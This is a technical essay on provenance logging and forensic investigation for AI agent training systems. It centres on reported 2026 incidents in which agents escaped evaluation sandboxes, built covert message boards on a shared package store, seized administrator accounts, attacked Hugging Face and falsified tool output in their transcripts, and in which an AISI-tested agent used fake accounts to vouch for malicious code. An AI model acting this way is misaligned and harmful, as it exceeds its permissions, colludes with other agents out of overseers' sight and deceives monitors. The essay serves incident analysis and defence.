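# Provenance logging and forensic reconstruction for agentic training infrastructure

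## Agents, training infrastructure and the records they leave

Provenance logging records which programs, files and network connections influence which others while a computer system runs. Forensic reconstruction later uses these records to establish what happened. Both come from computer security, where the suspect is usually a human intruder. AI developers now need them too, because AI models now take actions themselves, sometimes in ways nobody asked for.

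An agent is an AI model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line. The model writes text, a surrounding program executes any command in that text and returns the output to the model, and this repeats, often dozens of times. A run is one agent's complete attempt at one task, called a rollout when it happens in training. A transcript is the stored record of a run, including its prompts, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The chain of thought is the reasoning text the model writes before it acts or answers.

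In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done. Two months later, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. How well anyone can explain such an incident depends on what the training infrastructure recorded.

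### From task to weight update

Agents learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt is used to adjust the model's weights. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses for this, and divides the training loop into rollout, reward computation and policy update. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a single run at Amazon in finer steps and is a good guide to where records arise.

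The run begins when a worker process receives a task, which typically consists of a bug report, a code repository at a fixed version, a disk image with the necessary software, and tests. The worker requests a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands will execute, from the control plane, the services that start workloads, grant permissions and configure networks. At DeepSeek, an identity service checks the caller's rights, a placement engine samples a few suitable machines and picks the least loaded, and a component on that machine creates the sandbox. Control-plane and identity logs can show who requested the sandbox, with which image and network rights, and where it was placed. Huang and colleagues point out that the placement engine needs no durable state, because the platform can rebuild the cluster's state after a restart by polling the machines.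 This design is sensible for recovery, but the platform can run without a history of where sandboxes were placed, so someone has to decide to keep one.

Then the sandbox starts. Amazon uses containers, in which the model's code runs as root (the all-powerful user) on an operating-system kernel shared with other workloads. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement in which each task gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The choice affects what an investigator can see. On a shared kernel, a sensor on the host machine can record each process the agent starts and each file it opens. A microVM hides most of that activity inside its own kernel, so a sensor on the host can detect little beyond disk and network traffic, while a sensor inside the microVM runs where the agent may be root. Process starts, file accesses and similar activity are host events, and an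 audit log is a time-ordered record of events kept for later inspection.

As the model reasons and calls tools, it runs on GPU servers that are usually far from the sandbox, so something has to carry text between them. In the training system behind Alibaba's ROME model, which *Let It Flow* (2025) describes, a proxy intercepts every request from the sandbox to the model. The designers wanted consistency between training and deployment, but the proxy would also help an investigator. Agent programs compress old material to save space and give sub-agents separate contexts, so a list of earlier events in a run does not reliably show what text the model received at, for example, step 200. The intercepted request contains that text. *Let It Flow* also treats reasoning text as an optional part of a stored run, and without it an investigator loses the most direct evidence of why an agent acted.

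A transcript can be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. One version of Amazon's command-running program could report a failed command as successful if the status message arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues write that they cannot tell from their records how often this happened.

An agent may need software packages or web pages during a run, and developers often route these requests through shared services. In the research environment described in OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, containers fetched packages from internal mirrors and could reach some web content through a central cache. Each service can log the requests it answers, and network equipment can record flows, which show which address contacted which, when, and how much data passed. Flow records matter because a stated network policy may not be enforced. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labeled as denying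 outbound access, and all six reached the internet because only a patched version of the software installed the block.

When the agent stops, Amazon's trainer extracts the agent's code changes and applies them in a second sandbox, where tests produce the reward. The grader's records should include both the verdict and the conditions under which the tests ran. Among 500 reference solutions (known correct answers), 15 got different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when the test sandbox had no outbound network access. After grading, the trainer releases both sandboxes, and any file the agent left outside the extracted changes is lost unless someone has saved a copy of the disk.

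Last, the score changes the weights. Amazon's jobs use group relative policy optimisation, in which several runs attempt the same task and the learner compares them. In the standard form, run *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. The learner makes the actions of runs with a positive advantage more probable and those of runs with a negative advantage less so. Suppose one run in a group of eight passes the tests by cheating and seven fail. The cheating run's advantage is about 2.6, each of the others gets about −0.4, and training pushes hard towards the cheat. If all eight cheat and pass, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. A reward of 1 in the grader's log therefore does not show how much a run altered the model. For that an investigator needs the rewards of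 the whole group.

Records are harder to interpret when the model's weights are updated while agents are still running. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source training framework, the trainer updates the weights using one batch of runs while the next is already under way. DeepSeek's system can interrupt a run and resume it after an update, so one transcript can contain steps from two versions of the model. A usable record therefore has to show which weights produced each step. Researchers can then use checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, to load the model that acted or one close to it.

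### Who writes each record, and who can reach it

The table sets out the usual arrangement. Real systems vary, and an agent that breaks out of its sandbox changes the last column.

| Record | Usual writer | Can the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent program, or a proxy between it and the model | Not the stored copy, if that lies outside the sandbox; but the agent's actions shape the contents |
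| Host events | A sensor in the kernel or on the host machine | Yes, if the sensor or its files sit inside a sandbox where the agent is root |
| Network flows | Gateways, firewalls or a helper process beside the sandbox | Normally no |
| Shared-service logs | The package mirror, web cache or similar service | Not directly; an agent that takes over the service can |
| Control-plane and identity logs | The cluster's management services | Only with management rights |
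| Grader records | The trainer or grading program | Normally no, if grading happens in a separate sandbox |
| Checkpoints | The trainer | No direct access; rewards for the agent's runs change later ones |

Logs kept inside the sandbox are the most vulnerable. At DeepSeek, a small program in each sandbox executed commands and kept logs, and agents searched those logs for leaked answers. Agents also sent the program forged requests that appeared to come from the platform's legitimate user. A log that accepted such a request without verifying the sender would attribute the agent's command to the trainer. DeepSeek responded with access rules that apply to the agent's processes even when they run as root. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for training and evaluating agents over many sessions, keeps run artefacts and grading code under a different user account, in directories that the agent's account cannot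 list or read. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a framework for training coding agents, manages network restrictions through a privileged helper process that the agent cannot modify. That process would also be a natural place to record traffic.

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, and it is complete if no event that should have been recorded is missing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) assesses the two separately, examining what fraction of the agents' activity its data captured and then whether agents had changed that data. Amazon's service is an example of a failure of completeness alone. Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated workload in the cluster could run commands inside their sandboxes, and that such access to a grading sandbox could change the reward. They closed the hole with access tokens, but the service had kept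 no request logs, so there are none to check for earlier use of the hole.

Even complete and unaltered logs only list events. Analysts have to derive system provenance, the history of how processes, files and network connections influenced one another, from those events. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, make a similar distinction for agents, using "trace" for the material a run leaves behind and "execution provenance" for a structured account of the relations within that material. They also distinguish influence from support. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action while providing no evidence for it. An investigator reconstructing a run mostly wants to know what influenced the agent's actions.

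### Catching an act and explaining it

Monitoring is meant to catch an act as it happens, while reconstruction explains it afterwards. Both may use the same logs, but they place different demands on them. Under its plan for monitoring its agents' reasoning and tool use, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, which leaves time for little more than a judgement about one suspicious sequence. In its later review, OpenAI could search the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs, and it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

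A monitor can discard records that look harmless, but an investigator may need them later. A package download that seemed routine in May may turn out in July to be when one agent discovered another. So an organisation has to decide before any incident which evidence an investigation would need, and start collecting it. Security specialists call this forensic readiness.

### What an investigation has to answer

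METR agreed seven questions with OpenAI for its inquiry into the July incident. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the design of the test contributed. METR's broader proposal, as The Decoder reports it, also asks whether particular training jobs reinforced the behaviour, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For the purpose of deciding what to record, these come down to six questions:

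- What happened, and in what order? Host events, flows and service logs each give part of the sequence, and their clocks have to agree.
- Which run did it? Someone must be able to trace an action on a shared service back to one sandbox, and from there to one transcript.
- Who communicated with whom? A message counts as communication only if another agent read it, so records of writes are not enough.
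- What did each agent know? In practice this means what had entered the model's context before it acted.
- What did agents conceal? The best test compares the transcript with a record that the agent had no means of writing.
- What in training encouraged it? This takes old transcripts, the rewards they earned and the checkpoints that followed.

### Why the answers are hard to get

The first obstacle to reconstruction is the number of sandboxes. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, about 160 machines, serves roughly 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, or about 63 million over three weeks at that rate. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes and only one in a hundred lasts more than three hours, so a sandbox has almost certainly gone by the time anyone asks about it.

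One sandbox also does not always correspond to one run. Amazon's service can start sandboxes before any task needs them and can use the same grading sandbox up to eight times. DeepSeek pauses a microVM by saving its state and ending its process on the host, then resumes it in a new process, so a host log shows two processes for a single run. Agents at DeepSeek also build environments that the platform saves as templates for later runs. The company strips leftover data from these environments and gives builders separate accounts because information could otherwise pass between agents without a network message.

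Shared credentials make attribution harder. OpenAI by design gave many research workloads the same credential for Artifactory, its internal package store, so an analyst cannot tell from the service's log which run made a request. The analyst must instead match the request's network address and time against a control-plane record of which sandbox held that address at that second, since the cluster may soon give the address to another sandbox. Giving each run its own credential would remove most of this work. Delegation can also obscure identity. DeepSeek lets agents use the same management interface as people, create sub-projects and grant permissions within them, so the log must keep the whole chain of grants.

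The length of an incident can also complicate reconstruction. At OpenAI, nearly ten weeks passed between May 12, when an agent first left a message for others, and the July 19 alert that set off the full investigation. In an ordinary long intrusion, the attacker keeps a foothold on some machine, and investigators look for it there. Agents' runs end and their sandboxes vanish, but a file on a shared service can outlast both, and so can a habit that training has rewarded. The internal model that did most of the work in July had trained during the weeks when agents were already leaving each other notes. An investigator may therefore have to connect two runs that shared no machine or process and did not overlap in time.

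## The 2026 OpenAI incident: which records survived and which did not

OpenAI, Hugging Face, and METR (working with the research group Redwood Research) have each published a detailed account of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The accounts drew on different records, some of which had gaps that nobody could fill.

### From a stray file to a message board

The earliest known trace is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, at 07:59 UTC on April 20. OpenAI does not explain why the agent wrote it. OpenAI's first public account of the incident, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, began later. The software developer Willison (2026) summarised the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which starts with a training run on May 7. On May 8, an agent in that run attacked the store, failed,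 and found that it could leave files there. The April 20 file appeared in OpenAI's technical report three weeks after the talk. The report's entry covers only confirmed writes in 2026 to one copy of the store, so the earliest date could change again.

On May 12 an agent in training lacked a file its task required. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and at 17:06 left a note in the store asking for an upload. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for installing packages, so they could build this message board without exploiting any security flaw.

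On May 26, agents got the store to relay their requests to the internet. Meanwhile, agents in an unrelated workload were reaching Hugging Face through OpenAI's web cache. OpenAI can time eight of their steps to the minute, between 19:50 and 21:08, and has found no evidence that this workload was connected to the July intrusion. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board.

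By the evening of June 26, agents had administrator rights over the store and had created two administrator accounts of their own. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a series of connection attempts used to find open services, inside the research network. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. They also saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

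Agents then sent the store so much traffic that it failed late on July 4. An alert on July 5 led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and to add-ons that let agents run commands. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store came online at 01:16 on July 6.

### The second board and the intrusion

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents set up a new board, this time writing messages in the names of directories. OpenAI lists the first write at 16:01 UTC. METR dates the main board to about 23:00, and a less important board elsewhere in the store to about five hours earlier. OpenAI's time and METR's time for the main board may be compatible. According to METR, the agent that started the main board discovered it could create directories about seven hours before it used one to ask other agents for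 help, which would put the discovery at about 16:00. A service log can show when a directory appeared, but an investigator needs the transcript to tell whether the agent meant it as a message.

On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board (OpenAI counts 14 working credentials, METR counts two). At 04:38 on July 11 a Hugging Face server returned confidential configuration data to the agents, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters. By July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counts about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack.

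Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests involving the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, broke out of a container onto its host machine and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

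The link to Hugging Face came from files that agents had stored with a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's security team followed one of these files to an account that agents had used as a staging area. The team found Hugging Face credentials among the files it preserved from that account, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems, and its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's store. The decisive match therefore depended on evidence held outside OpenAI and came a week after the attack had ended.

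OpenAI's explanation also changed as investigators read more of the records. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and did not mention a message board. METR later concluded from the agents' reasoning that most of them wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. They already knew how to compute the flags, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag not obtained in the intended way.

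### How shared credentials weakened attribution

OpenAI removed the shared package-store credential from new workloads after July 5, but the store's log still could not show by name which run had posted a message. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents posted the messages on the July board using requests without credentials, so the log had no account names for them.

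The board identified agents only by names they chose themselves, and any agent could post under any name. On July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, under 1% of the roughly 63,000 text messages on the board. METR was at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. It became confident that names were usually consistent only once it had a nearly complete set of transcripts and could trace messages to the runs that produced them.

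Agents also shared stolen credentials. Once a Hugging Face token was on the board, any of several hundred agents could use it, and Hugging Face's logs would record the same token each time. A theft could also enable new access days later. On July 13, agents stole the key that the package store used to sign administrator tokens. On July 19, agents running on a different model found signing material in a file that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to make a new administrator token. An investigator who started from the July 19 login would find a valid token and no break-in that day to explain it.

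### Why separate alerts stayed separate

OpenAI had several warnings before July 19. An internal team saw the board in late May, responders saw it again on June 27, and on July 5 other evidence showed that someone had taken over the package store. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response on July 5 did not know of the board or understand its significance. The company's logs and staff had already revealed the board twice, so the failure was mainly in passing that information on. OpenAI says this happened because such agent behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories for safety incidents or security incidents.

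That gap affected the repair on July 5, when responders treated the problem as a compromised service. They closed the known route to administrator rights and rebuilt the store, which cleared the board only as a side effect. Anyone who had read the May and June findings together would have known that agents in separate runs were looking for ways to communicate and would probably look again.

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested these monitors on the incident after using it to improve their recall. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on June 27, when they identified the right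 evaluation and let it continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring in place was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

### What survived

| Record | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| First message board, May to early July | OpenAI preserved the store's storage on July 5; the rebuild cleared the live board |
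| Second message board, from July 8 | OpenAI copied it on July 20 |
| Requests to the web cache and package store | OpenAI retained enough to time individual requests, some with their response codes |
| Transcripts | OpenAI retained them with the agents' reasoning, but many lack some activity |
| Files staged at Organization 1 | OpenAI preserved them |
| Compromised host machines | OpenAI wiped and reinstalled them; its report does not mention copying the disks first |
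| Weights of the main model | OpenAI encrypted them and locked them away |

The fate of the first board is less clear than the table suggests. Willison lists the deletion of its messages as part of OpenAI's response to the outage, and OpenAI told METR that the switch to a new store had erased them. Both statements fit with OpenAI's report if the messages survive in the storage it set aside, though OpenAI does not say that they do. METR received none of them, and only one transcript from before the rebuild. OpenAI assured METR that no critical step in the incident fell between June 26 and July 6, but its own timeline puts the first confirmed use of the command-running add-ons on June 29. No outsider has checked the records of the weeks in which agents learned to communicate this way.

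The weights still exist, but they were of little use to the investigators. METR could not run the research model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

METR's copy of the second board came from one area of the package store and held about 20 million entries (files and directories). Agents usually began a message with the letters "zz", as did about 1.2 million of the entries. Most of these were fragments, since a single file could be split across hundreds or thousands of entries. METR identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and estimated that the entries it could not classify would bring the total above 70,000. It decoded 4,489 of the files. With an OpenAI researcher's help, it also sampled the other 18.8 million entries and found no deliberate messages. Over 90% seemed to come from agents cheating on security tasks, and less than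 5% looked like ordinary package traffic.

OpenAI also gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). It found most of these by searching the ExploitGym runs of July 7 to 13 for the board's location, which returned 1,074 runs of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The rest came from an earlier search for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that week, so METR saw a small fraction of the runs. The transcripts would not include an agent that misbehaved without accessing the board, unless the earlier search had found it.

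The public has less evidence. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompts its researchers gave the agents and is almost all text, while Hugging Face's report contains code and evidence from its systems. METR saw the prompts and reports that the researchers told each agent to use only the specified flaw.

### What is missing

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them from clues in the transcripts. Most of these estimates appear accurate to within minutes, but some near the start or end of a run could be hours off. METR therefore cannot be sure of the order of closely spaced events, such as which agent first falsified a tool's output.

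Container resets removed other records. Occasionally an agent's container crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and memory but left its messages on the board. METR found one agent reasoning about messages it had written but did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3–4% of agents' activity after they had found the board. The losses were uneven and may be worst in the hours that matter most, because the two largest waves of resets came late on July 10 and early on July 11, close to the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

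Some transcripts end before the agent stopped posting. METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. It succeeded for 93 and identified the likely author of six more. Three of the 100 messages were posted between half an hour and three and a half hours after their author's transcript ended. METR concludes that its set of transcripts includes the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and captures a little over 90% of the activity itself. These estimates are reasonable, though a sample of 100 cannot by itself rule out a figure slightly below 95% for the first.

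At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the board's agents stopped at once, and by early that morning all eleven of the attack's leading coordinators had stopped too. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know which one, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for it. The control-plane log is the natural place to look.

Agents also left messages outside the board, in other parts of the package store, on outside services and in Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that METR's copy contains at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the store. METR thinks this is about right but did not examine it closely. The figure excludes messages exchanged outside the store, which METR's searches suggest were a small minority.

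Finally, the copy dates from July 20, after agents had become able to alter the original. METR found attempts by agents to edit or delete messages but no successful ones, and it thinks a significant change is unlikely. However, its transcripts come from runs launched on or before July 13. METR notes that by July 19 agents had administrator access to the cluster running the store, which would have made tampering fairly easy. OpenAI's timeline suggests the store was exposed for longer, since agents had already forged administrator access to the store itself on the morning of July 13.

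OpenAI's report is the only detailed account of the days after July 13. The secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used them. Its timeline also records that at 17:11 that day, workloads and disk volumes that agents had created were gone and a clean-up had taken place. This was 26 minutes before responders began stopping runs, and the entry does not identify who removed the workloads and volumes.

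### Falsified tool output

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only whether the flag was correct, but the agents did not know this. They had read the published description of the test and expected a scorer to review their transcripts, so they put great effort into changing what those transcripts would show.

METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified tool output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one case, an agent ran a harmless command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small trials of this kind and easy to recognise. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed some cases it already knew about. A careful falsification would also be hard to detect by design.

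By July 11, some agents could make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another, so a reader would be wrong about both the action and its result. The agents still left evidence, because the transcript showed their preparatory steps and they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR also looked for agents that had rewritten earlier transcript entries and found none that had succeeded.

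OpenAI describes the same behaviour as attempts by models to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, and states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. However, METR found the false output in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied as the record of each run.

OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a different log that the false output never reached. If so, OpenAI has not said which log that is or why METR did not receive it. Alternatively, OpenAI may mean only that no agent altered an entry after the system stored it. METR's findings are consistent with that, but it would be a much weaker assurance, because an output that was false when stored would still be false.

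Timing does not explain the difference either. METR discovered the falsified output during its last visit to OpenAI, on August 15 and 16, after it had received the larger set of transcripts. It sent OpenAI a revised report on August 19 and received final edits on August 24, two days before both reports came out. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance and could not respond to it. Settling the question would require comparing the affected transcripts with an independent record of the commands the machines executed. METR's main sources were the board and the transcripts, and neither report describes such a comparison.

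### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first changes during the response. On July 20 it required all workloads in its research container service to run in microVMs, and it later removed the package store from that service. It is also setting a common minimum for monitoring identity and access, networks and the control plane across its research environments. It is installing more sensors on host machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain extra privileges. It checks approved network connections for intrusions, data leaving the environment and unusual traffic volumes. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automated probes that test whether its controls work.

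Better identity monitoring addresses a weakness in the earlier setup. Agents created their own administrator accounts in the package store on June 26, and responders found evidence of one only on July 5, after the store had failed. The new baseline will help with such cases if it covers accounts inside individual services, but OpenAI does not say whether it does. The move to microVMs makes host sensors less informative, and OpenAI does not say whether its new sensors run inside or outside the microVMs.

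According to its August 26 summary, OpenAI now also requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers every workload that involves tools. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default on June 27, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

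The published plan deals mostly with detecting and stopping an incident. OpenAI says it is improving its collection of security logs but does not say how long it will keep them. It also does not commit to giving each run its own credentials or to recording the time of each action, both of which investigators lacked in July.

Alabama has since subpoenaed OpenAI over its oversight and safeguards, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Pennsylvania announcement describes the experimental model as one OpenAI "released", but OpenAI says it never intended the model for public release. These inquiries could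 bring out records METR never received. The most useful would be the storage OpenAI set aside on July 5 and the transcripts from the week after July 13.

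## How three investigations turned logs into timelines

Hugging Face reconstructed the July intrusion from the commands that agents ran, while METR and Redwood used the agents' messages and reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, investigated a smaller incident in the same month and found that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub and created fake identities to vouch for it.

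### What each team started from

Hugging Face's own logs covered its dataset-processing machines, its containers and the requests to its API. They could not cover the source of the attack, a publicly reachable test sandbox run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's account of the analysis that followed. Analysts recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They linked the actions to shell commands and test submissions, then matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs.

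The matching was important because agents had root on the Modal sandbox and could have altered its logs. When an action also appears in Hugging Face's logs, an investigator has a second record that the agents would have had to alter separately. Actions that never touched Hugging Face have no such confirmation, and these probably include much of the work on July 9, when agents were still setting up their command channel. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 3,779 actions on that day and a peak of 7,677 on July 11. Its five daily counts add up to 17,613, which matches the total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. METR found in a separate set of records that traffic on the agents' message board also peaked on July 11.

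AISI's first lead was a network monitoring alert on July 28, which flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The staff running the evaluation checked the agent's activity, found the malicious code submission, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. The alert came three days after the behaviour began because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

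| | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs from the Modal sandbox, platform logs | Copy of the message board, transcripts | Transcripts, network monitoring, activity on GitHub |
| Amount | 17,613 actions | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files | 122 runs |
| Agents' reasoning | Not available | Available in full | Available, published in summary |
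| Check on completeness | Comparison with platform logs | Tracing of 100 sampled messages | Review of every run |

The teams also counted different things. An action in Hugging Face's total is roughly one command. AISI counted each distinct step beyond the limits of the test, and one step could take many commands. Most of its 19 steps came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

Without the agents' reasoning, Hugging Face could establish what happened on its systems but had to guess at the rest. Its timeline refers to "the agent", but METR counted about 700 agents. The commands were consistent both with trying to steal test solutions and with trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal solutions, whereas METR concluded from the reasoning that most agents wanted to learn about the scorer.

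Platform logs were better than transcripts for showing what the agents had not done. According to noze, network flow logs ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. Hugging Face also found that its published software packages matched their expected digests (short codes that change if the contents change). A transcript could not have settled either point, because an agent's account of its own actions may be incomplete.

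### Decoding and linking the entries

Much of the agents' traffic in Hugging Face's logs was unreadable at first. According to noze, the agents compressed their data, combined it with a secret key using XOR, and split the result into chunks. Each message carried a sequence number and a checksum for detecting errors. To read a message, an analyst had to collect its chunks, put them in order, reverse the XOR with the right key, and decompress the result.

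A plain text search therefore missed most of the leaked secrets. noze reports that such a search found only 25% of them, and that analysts recovered four times as many after reproducing the key. These figures appear to express the same ratio, so the 25% is probably a share of the secrets found by decoding and doesn't account for any that both methods missed. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, also reports that simple scans overlooked the encoded data, without giving a figure. A company that replaced only the credentials it found by text search would have failed to replace three out of four of those known to have leaked.

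Decoding also depends on keeping the raw data. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside researchers published on September 25, describes hundreds of encoding formats. The agents had stored some scripts in chains of shortened web links, and the keys to some encrypted pieces appeared only in other chains. Dropping or truncating a few log entries could therefore have made other, intact entries useless.

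METR, by contrast, could read most messages, but they made little sense on their own. The first message on the main board was a heavily abbreviated request for ideas about a bug with "no consumer", and METR learned only from its author's transcript that the author thought its task was impossible. METR therefore set out to link each message to the run that wrote it and the runs that read it.

METR built a database of the messages with GPT-5.6 Sol, which went through the transcripts one context window at a time (the stretch of text a model can take in at once). In each window, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, and summarised them in context. A read counted only if the agent did something with the message. METR then matched writes to reads by shared identifiers. The database contained about 110,000 messages, more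 than the board itself, probably because it included some duplicates and posts that agents had tried and failed to make.

METR used the links to trace influence through several agents. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received assignments that came from one coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the plausible range for the true share is wide, roughly 15% to 49%, but even 15% would mean that one agent's instructions reached many supposedly isolated runs.

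Links could also help test an agent's claims. On the evening of July 9, one agent told others to stop an experiment because the volunteers running it had gone silent. METR checked when runs had ended and found that seven had stopped in the five minutes before the warning. No other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. METR did not confirm that the experiment had caused the stops, though the timing makes it likely.

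AISI's worst case shows why investigators need an agent's transcript as well as the public record. Willison (2026) describes a figure from AISI's technical report that sets GitHub comments next to summaries of the agent's reasoning over about 34 hours. After someone warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it from one account and then praised the code from another. It had planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that the second would look independent. A visitor to GitHub would have seen two users agreeing. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone relying on the visible page could have been misled about the order of events.

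Even with access to the agent's reasoning, AISI was unsure when the agent understood that it was acting on real people and whether it thought they were part of a fictional test. In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why the agent acted as it did, and Anthropic, which made the model, carried out its own analysis.

### Estimating how much was missing

METR twice tested its transcripts by trying to trace 100 random board messages to their authors, and the first test revealed a serious gap. In early August, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI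 estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI had preferred to publish and state the gap, because collecting everything METR had asked for would take much longer. After the larger test, it invited METR back to analyse a more complete set. Most of METR's findings about collaboration came from this last visit. A 100-message sample had shown that the investigators had only a minority of the evidence, which they could not have known from the transcripts alone.

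In the second test, on the larger set, an analysis agent tried other methods whenever its first search failed. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more.

How far can such a sample be trusted? One standard approach is to find the lowest true share *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For 99 authors found out of 100, the lower limit solves

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*⁹⁹(1 − *p*) = 0.025,

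where the left side is the probability of finding at least 99. The solution is about 94.5%. For the 93 exact actions, the corresponding range runs from about 86% to 97%. METR's estimate that it had a little over 90% of the activity is therefore sensible, but the loss could have been nearly one action in seven.

These percentages describe messages, so an agent that posted 500 times counted 500 times as much as one that posted once. An agent that read the board and acted on what it found but never posted would not affect the estimate. METR also left files out of the sample. Agents used files to share working code, including the tools for falsifying output, so testing them too would have been valuable.

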